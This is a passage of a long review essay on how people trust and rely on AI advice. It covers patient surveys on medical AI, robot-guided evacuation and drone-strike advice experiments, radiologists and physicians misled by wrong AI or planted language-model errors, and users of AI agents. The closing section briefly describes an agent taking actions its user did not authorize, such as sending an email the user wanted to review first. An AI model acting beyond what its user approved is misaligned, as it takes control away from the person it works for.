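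Uniqueness neglect explains later results less well. Participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues judged advice to other patients, where uniqueness neglect should matter little, yet they still rated the AI lower. They gave lower ratings even when a doctor was involved, and people judging physicians who use AI also rated them lower. The participants had to imagine themselves as the patient, so they may still have worried that AI would overlook what was unique about them. But the lower empathy ratings suggest another explanation, that patients want someone to care about them as well as to know the details of their case.

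Uniqueness neglect also does little to explain the bottom of Pew's list. An insurer's AI might overlook what is special about a claim, but a clerk might too. A chatbot that refers in its answer to a patient's age, medicines and previous illnesses gives patients less reason to worry that it will overlook what is special about them than the systems people imagined in 2019 did. No experiment here tests whether that worry has faded since then.

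There was also a dispute over how much weight patients give to their dislike of AI. Psychologists Pezzo and Beckstead asked whether Longoni and colleagues meant that patients refuse AI however good it is, or that they count it as one drawback among other considerations. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they meant the latter: people resist AI when everything else is equal. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed this but warned that other researchers could easily cite the work as showing a flat refusal. A University of Michigan study supports the milder reading. Patients seem willing to accept AI, especially when it performs very well, but are much more comfortable when there is human oversight, according to Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?*

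### The available alternative

Most of these experiments compare AI with a doctor or nurse who is available and has time, but many patients don't have that choice. In 2026 the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago found that people without regular access to care trusted AI for health information slightly more than people with regular access did. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the largest increases in use over the previous year were among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users.

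The difference in trust is small, and people without regular care differ from others in many ways, so the lack of a doctor may not cause it. The difference is consistent with the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, in which people were averse to AI when the alternative was an expert and indifferent when it was not.

Among the chatbot users the Pew Research Center (2026) asked, 55% used chatbots to get health information quickly, 43% to get it at little or no cost, and 35% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. People can have any of these reasons without believing that a chatbot is better than a doctor, because a doctor may be slow, expensive or embarrassing to ask.

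Only 22% of lower-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 43% of higher-income adults, and they were also less open to AI for all eight tasks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people turned to AI mainly because they lack a doctor. One possible explanation, which neither survey tested, is that the two findings may concern different situations. NORC asked about AI as a source of information, which can be better than nothing for someone without a doctor. Pew asked about AI inside a doctor's practice, where patients who already get little of the doctor's time might fear getting even less.

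Distrust of doctors may also make AI more appealing by comparison. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Their trust in AI may depend more on their opinion of doctors than on what they know about AI.

### Wary of AI, but accepting its answers

Most Americans are uncomfortable with AI being used in their diagnosis, but participants in experiments accept doubtful AI answers about as readily as answers from a doctor. Differences in the questions, the people and the labels could each help explain this discrepancy.

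The choice of question matters. "Would you be comfortable if your doctor used AI?" is about a practice, while "Is this answer trustworthy?" is about a paragraph of text. Even similar questions can give different results once people have something concrete in mind. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll of 1,522 US adults, trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% after they saw examples of its use. One example was a tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. All 65 examples were positive, however, so the rise shows how easily answers move but not what people would think after a balanced account.

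Differences between samples explain less. Shekar and colleagues recruited online, and their participants, mostly aged 18 to 49, were perhaps more at ease with technology than the public. But young adults are the most uncomfortable group in the Pew survey, so the participants' age should have made them warier. Reis and colleagues also found that labels had much the same effect in a representative British sample as in their international one.

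Pew's own sample also shows both wariness of medical AI and use of it. A quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and nearly all who use them for health information find it at least somewhat helpful, according to another Pew Research Center report on the same survey (2026). These findings don't prove that anyone is inconsistent, since the quarter who consult chatbots could all be among the 30% who are comfortable with a doctor using AI for diagnosis. A person can also consistently ask a chatbot for a first guess and want a doctor to make the diagnosis without one.

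People can like what an AI writes but dislike knowing that an AI wrote it. In a Duke University study reported in HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025), people mildly preferred messages written by AI to those written by clinicians, but were more satisfied when told that a human was the author.

Labels would not solve the problem of wrong advice, though, because an AI's good and bad answers would carry the same label. Suppose people accept 95% of sound answers and 87% of doubtful ones, the shares that participants judged valid in the study by Shekar and colleagues. If an "AI" label made them reject one in ten of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, they would still accept 78% of the doubtful answers and would reject about 15% of the sound ones instead of 5%.

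An "AI" label may lower trust in accurate answers without lowering trust in inaccurate ones. Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled the AI answers shown to their third group, and participants trusted the accurate answers less when the label was "AI" than when it was "doctor". The label made no detectable difference for the low-accuracy answers, but only about 33 people saw each label, too few to rule out a modest effect.

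Almost all this evidence comes from people imagining an illness. Swain and colleagues cite an exception, a Dutch study of a real skin cancer app. The app's users had three to four times as many insurance claims for harmless skin lesions as other people. Claims were still twice as common among users the app rated low risk, which suggests that many were not reassured. These patients, who had a worrying mole and could see a doctor, may have relied on the app too little.

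## Emergencies and military decisions

Someone in a smoky corridor or at an air-defence screen may have only seconds to decide whether to trust a system, and may not be able to undo a mistake, whereas a patient who doubts an app's assessment of a mole can usually wait and see a doctor. Military crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot missile helped cause two accidents that killed three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

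High stakes might make people examine a machine's advice more carefully, while time pressure might stop them from examining it at all.

### The evacuation robot

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. Each participant first followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and half of the participants saw it perform badly on the way. It led people into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

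Once the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had originally come through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make a mistake minutes earlier.

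Two other people never left the room, according to the technology site Ubergizmo (2016), so the 26 are only those who chose a way out. Only about 13 of them had seen the robot fail. Even if all 13 followed it, the true rate of following among people who had seen it fail could be as low as about 75%. Following the robot was also not absurd, because the familiar way out led into a smoky hallway.

Participants' trust in the robot is harder to excuse in the follow-up tests. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the other 16 must have too. Participants questioned the robot's directions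 only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, but Georgia Tech's account gives no reasons from the participants themselves. Some participants may have guessed that the fire was staged. Although the researchers had hidden the study's purpose and the smoke and alarm were realistic, the participants knew they were in a study about robots and had met an emergency robot shortly before the emergency. Anyone who suspected a test had nothing to lose by following the robot, and may have thought the researchers wanted them to. Following it for those reasons would be reliance without trust, since trust requires some possibility of harm.

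A later experiment with more people found a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 unsuspecting participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. 95% followed it. The experiment mainly compared people alone with people in groups, and one design of robot system with another. It therefore supports the finding that people follow such robots, but not the more surprising one that earlier mistakes make no difference. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Alan Wagner worked on both.

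People do not follow robots in every simulated emergency. Georgia Tech reports that in computer simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which most participants followed groups of people running towards one exit instead of a robot going to another. In the 2016 experiment there was no crowd, so the robot was the only guide apart from the exit signs.

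### Random advice in a simulated drone mission

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people entirely random advice, whereas the robot's advice in the fire might have been good. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

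The robot disagreed with the first answer in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not that answer was right. Participants were warned in its introduction that it could be wrong, and they did not learn during the task which answers were correct. To make the stakes vivid, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
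| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance in the rounds where the robot disagreed with them. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, and participants hardly ever changed their answers in the other half, so its advice lowered accuracy over the whole task by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

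The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same figure on a screen. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65% of those with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

Changing an answer could be reasonable. When a person and an adviser disagree on a yes-or-no question, the person should go with whichever of them is right more often, provided their errors are independent. A participant who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time should expect the robot to be right in about 69% of their disagreements. The participants' mistake was to consider the robot that trustworthy with almost no evidence.

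They also had little chance to correct it. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with this participant in about four of the 12 rounds on average, with about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing in six or more. Six disagreements were therefore only weak evidence that the robot was unreliable. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not design the task to resemble real military target identification, and that it was not especially stressful. Their results show how people treat an unproven adviser when they are unsure of themselves, but cannot explain any actual strike.

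### Experience with AI and the identification of aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested a larger and more varied group, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to use an aircraft's shape to tell whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, usually receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst after each judgment. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

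The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who knew a little to rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest.

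The fall is less certain than the rise because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. The 16% seems to be the fitted curve's value at a score of 1. At the highest scores anyone reached, the published coefficients imply about 19%, close to where the curve began. Participants also had their experience before the study, so something else about experienced people may explain the pattern.

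The curve also doesn't measure over-reliance directly, because it counts changes to both right and wrong answers. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence that experience improves calibration. As their experience with AI increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

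Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the others did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong AI advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

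The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. It should be based only on rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. For the public, it is based on 1,592 trials, roughly the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in about 45% of them). Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have already given the same answer as the AI.

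Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they don't claim to have shown it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways. Experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for group. Cadets paid more attention than the public to the adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%).

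### When trust falls further than reliance

The cadets' general trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they followed wrong advice roughly half as often. A questionnaire about AI in general would not have predicted this.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, looked at what happens when trust changes. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants' reported trust in an AI fell after they saw it make errors, but their reliance on it fell less. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk lowered trust in AI compared with trust in a human adviser, and again affected what people said more than what they did. The second experiment is the most direct test of the effect of stakes because the researchers varied the risk. Neither the drone task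 nor the aircraft task had a low-stakes version for comparison.

Fike and colleagues present this as a general concern about high-risk systems, but they reviewed only six papers. Just one deliberately introduced AI errors, and most did not measure how reliance changed. In several, the risk was fictional and participants had nothing to lose. Everett and colleagues cite a similar result from a preprint on moral advice. People in several cultures said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgments about as much after advice from either.

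Reliance can reasonably fall less than trust. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone and thinks an AI is right 90% of the time. After seeing some errors, they lower their estimate to 75%. A questionnaire should show that their trust has fallen, but the AI still seems more accurate than they are, so they should keep following it whenever the two disagree. They would be wrong to continue only if their estimate fell below 60%. To tell stubborn over-reliance from a sensible choice, researchers need to know how accurate people think the AI is and how accurate they think they are themselves, and a trust rating on a five-point scale measures neither.

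### Why people defer

People may defer because they have no time to check, but none of these studies isolates the effect of time pressure. In the drone experiments, participants deferred even though they could take as long as they liked to answer, but they had nothing to check because the symbols had vanished. In the aircraft task, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time (seven seconds instead of ten) and better-hidden features, so either could be the cause. The evacuation experiments had no version without an alarm in the same building.

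Time pressure can still limit the remedies. A robot could explain its directions, but Nayyar (2020) points out that explanations may slow an evacuation and that emergency workers learn to avoid conversation for this reason. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see an AI's recommendation, but their participants had already committed to an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

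Other results also suggest that people defer because they doubt themselves. In the first drone experiment, participants who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who saw a larger gap changed their answers more readily. In the aircraft task, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. These are associations, and people who doubt themselves may also be worse at the task. A stronger test would give people of equal skill different feedback about how well they had done.

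People might also defer so that the decision and the blame are no longer entirely theirs. Holbrook and colleagues argue that people deferred at least partly because they believed the robot was competent, since participants who thought it more intelligent deferred more. But someone who is torn and then sides with a much better judge should become more confident, and after people changed their answers, their confidence did not rise in the first experiment and rose by about four points in the second. Some participants may have given way without being convinced. However, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they still felt responsible for the killing. The researchers did not ask participants who they thought would be to blame, so the experiments cannot show whether people deferred to share the blame.

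Volunteers working alone also have no commander and no standing orders. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, in which case the error would be the organisation's rather than a misjudgment by the operator. According to Horowitz and Kahn, established practice in the Patriot accidents was to default to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues propose testing the effect of such procedures in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

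## Doctors and other professionals advised by AI

The volunteers in the drone experiments had little skill for judging the robot's advice. Radiologists, by contrast, have years of training, and hospitals that give them AI advice count on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

Two kinds of experience might help them do so. *Task expertise* is skill at the job, such as reading X-rays. Experience with AI is knowledge of how such systems behave and where they fail. A senior surgeon may lack this knowledge, which a programmer may gain from using coding agents every day. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft study mainly concerned experience with AI, whereas most studies of doctors concern task expertise.

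### Chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave diagnostic advice on eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Internists and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing at a level comparable to experts. Each participant received six correct pieces of advice and two that were wrong but plausible. Participants rated the advice on seven-point scales and either accepted the diagnosis or gave a different one.

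| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rated wrong advice lower than right advice by | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rated "AI" advice lower than "human" advice by | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Over-reliance (accepted wrong advice) | about 50% | about 62% |
| Under-reliance (rejected right advice) | about 10% | about 25% |

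The last two rows follow from the other figures that Gaube and colleagues published. Radiologists did better than the other physicians on both counts, but they still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. Their ratings suggest a much larger advantage, because they marked wrong advice down by a full point, two and a half times as much as the other physicians did.

Radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labeled "AI", but the label made no significant difference to anyone's diagnoses. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists would therefore have overestimated how much they resisted the AI.

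Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and stress how much individuals varied. But each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, so chance alone would produce much of this variation. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, close to the 28% the study found for each group. This may be why nothing the researchers measured about participants, including their self-reported knowledge of AI, predicted who was susceptible.

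Participants saw the advice before answering, and no group worked without advice, so some might have made the same mistakes alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Their accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI's advice was wrong.

### Mammograms and brain scans

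*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

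| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that checked results only while its AI was working properly would hardly notice which readers depended on it. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than when the suggestions were right.

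Inexperienced mammogram readers rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Anyone who believes this should defer to the AI, so their mistake was mostly in the belief. The experiment encouraged that belief because the AI's first ten answers were all correct. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would start that well only about 3% of the time, so anyone who noticed had good reason to expect a better system. Experience with an AI can mislead people if the work they see is unrepresentative.

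*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that AI errors swayed inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are unaffected by AI errors.

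An AI can also change how doctors manage a patient without changing how they read the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with correct management, happened in 4.3% of evaluations. A study that scored only the BI-RADS category would have missed most of this over-reliance.

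### Language models with planted errors

Doctors can choose when to consult a language model, and its answer gives them a whole argument to assess. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

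Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages probably understate the harm an error did to the reasoning of someone who read it, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound and only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors did considerable harm even though every participant had taken the course, but without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced that harm.

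*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep physicians from relying too much on AI. The 72 participants, all physicians with AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose answers contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

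The cues showed physicians where to look more closely, which general training in AI cannot do. But the cues may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When several models tend to make the same mistake, the traffic light could turn green for a wrong answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model had made by itself in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested CORA, a skin-disease assistant built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout that looks up and cites medical texts. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. They corrected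 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

### Why expertise protects only in places

People recognise a wrong answer most easily when they know the right one. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared how people judged a simulated AI on familiar and unfamiliar material. In one group, 150 people judged whether the AI had named shapes correctly. Some were familiar shapes, such as circles and triangles, and others were shapes the researchers had invented and given names like "Pyrangle". Another 150 people did the same with common animals and obscure ones such as the markhor, a wild goat.

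Participants correctly judged the AI's answers for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 49.8% of invented ones, no better than chance. For animals, the figures were 90.4% and 49.2%. The result for invented shapes was almost guaranteed, since nobody could have known them. When participants had no knowledge to go on, they judged the AI by how it had just done on something familiar. If it had named the previous familiar shape correctly, the odds that they accepted its name for an invented one were about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise accept half of these names would then accept about 62%.

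This would explain why experience helped in the X-ray and mammogram studies but didn't fully protect anyone from wrong advice. More experienced readers can reach their own answer for more of the images, but not all of them. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, whether the advice was right or wrong made an especially large difference to results on two X-rays with disease in places readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check.

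Users can judge an AI's answers on unfamiliar topics by its answers on familiar ones if it is about equally good at both, but that may not be true in medicine. When Chanda and colleagues tested several language models without CORA's look-up system, the models tended to do worse on rarer groups of skin disease. A dermatologist who sees a model get common rashes right could therefore trust it too much on the rare conditions where help would be most welcome.

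Physicians could also check the sources CORA cited. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. They could see that a passage was about the right disease, but they could not tell from this whether CORA's answer was correct. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally.

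### Experts who discount good advice

Experts can also err by rejecting advice that would have helped them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, names this risk alongside automation bias. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's preference for algorithms weakened when they had a lot of expertise in the subject.

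The experiment with CORA makes it possible to compare the two failures in the same physicians:

| | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) | 61 (36%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) | 17 (35%) |

Under-reliance and over-reliance occurred at almost the same rate, but under-reliance caused more wrong answers because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. By rejecting CORA's advice, the physicians kept 31 right answers but missed 61 corrections. If they had accepted all of its answers, they would have scored about 87.5% instead of 82.6%. Their scepticism was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a missed melanoma, but it is less likely for a choice between two creams.

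Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a similar loss. They gave 20 cases, ranging from easy to hard, to 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was more accurate alone than any group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. Radiologists with its advice still gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 75% to 94% of the cases where it was right, depending on how it presented its answer. Among specialists working on cases from their own field, those whose advice included step-by-step reasoning were about 13 percentage points more accurate than those who had no advice.

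An earlier trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use the model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

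Professional pride may explain part of the gap, but doctors may also have asked the model poor questions or run out of time. The comparison also favours the model, because someone had already written out each case with the relevant facts. In a real consultation, the doctor has to gather those facts first.

Other evidence suggests that some doctors are reluctant to let an AI correct them. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, including one in which ear, nose and throat doctors said a trustworthy AI would agree with their clinical judgment. An AI can correct a doctor's mistake only by disagreeing, so if disagreement makes it seem less trustworthy, doctors will discount the advice that could have helped them most.

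Bad experiences with older technology may also make experts more sceptical of a new AI system, whether or not it deserves it. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a pilot study of mammography, said that earlier computer aids had disappointed many colleagues, who might distrust AI as a result.

### Repeated use in credit rating

In most of the medical experiments, doctors took part in a single session and never learned whether the advice had been right. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, followed people over three sessions in each of six studies of corporate credit rating. Participants estimated a company's rating, saw an estimate from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and decided whether to change their own. They also received feedback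 on their own accuracy and the AI's.

*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that over time participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they gave its advice more weight, and their accuracy improved. The shift in first estimates need not mean that trust grew. The AI was usually closer to the truth, so anyone who learned the task from feedback would have moved towards its estimates even without trusting it. The greater weight participants gave its advice is better evidence that reliance grew.

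Even so, most participants ended up somewhere between their own estimate and the AI's. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, which means starting from a first number and adjusting too little. When the AI's estimate was further from their own, people revised more but closed a smaller share of the gap. In an invented example, a person who first estimates 60 might settle on 64 if the AI estimates 70, which closes 40% of the gap. If the AI estimates 90, they might settle on 69, which is a bigger change but closes only 30% of the gap. Moving further towards the AI made answers more accurate, so people lost accuracy by adjusting too little.

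In some studies, participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year. They followed the AI more readily when its estimate was close to the old rating, and relied on their own judgment when the two conflicted. People also anchored on their own estimates when a human advised them, slightly more than when an AI did. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results, but the studies mostly describe people learning a task and may not apply to experienced credit analysts.

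### When each failure occurs

People are most likely to over-rely on AI when they have no confident answer of their own or cannot check the AI's, and most likely to under-rely on it when they have already settled on a very different answer. The same doctor can therefore accept a wrong diagnosis of an unfamiliar condition and reject a correct diagnosis of a condition they think they know.

Whether doctors see an AI's advice before or after judging a case themselves may also matter. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague's opinion, whereas an AI's diagnosis that appears first may lead them to look for signs that confirm it. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and helped little afterwards. Yet the physicians who used CORA gained almost 12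 percentage points even though they had already answered. Answering first may also fail to protect doctors from bad advice if, like the drone volunteers, they have little confidence in their answer.

Whether doctors do more harm by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice depends on how good the AI is compared with the doctor. As models improve, the specialist is more often the one who is wrong when the two disagree, so habitually overruling the AI does more harm. The remaining errors may also become harder to catch, because doctors will see them less often and have less reason to look for them. Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it would be with a good system. It made up a quarter of the advice on chest X-rays and half of the recommendations in the chatbot trial groups that were given flawed advice.

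Gaube and colleagues suggest showing AI advice only when a doctor asks for it, since people tend to give more weight to their own judgment when they have a choice. The GPT-4o trial worked this way, but the planted errors still lowered doctors' scores.

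## AI agents that act for the user

Doctors who get advice from an AI still decide what to do with it. An *AI agent* can act by itself, for example by sending an email, editing a file, buying a ticket or running a command on someone's computer. The user then has to judge both whether the action was right and whether they authorized it. For example, an agent may send a professor a polite and accurate email that the student wanted to reread first.

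Users can also rely on agents in new ways, either by approving each action when the agent asks or by letting it act and checking the results later. Approving an action is harder to score as right or wrong than accepting a diagnosis, because a user who approves an action they didn't request has authorized it.

### Five tasks for one agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to give five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. After each task, they answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

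| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
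| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. But they did not think the email needed significantly more supervision, or feel a significantly greater need to check the result.

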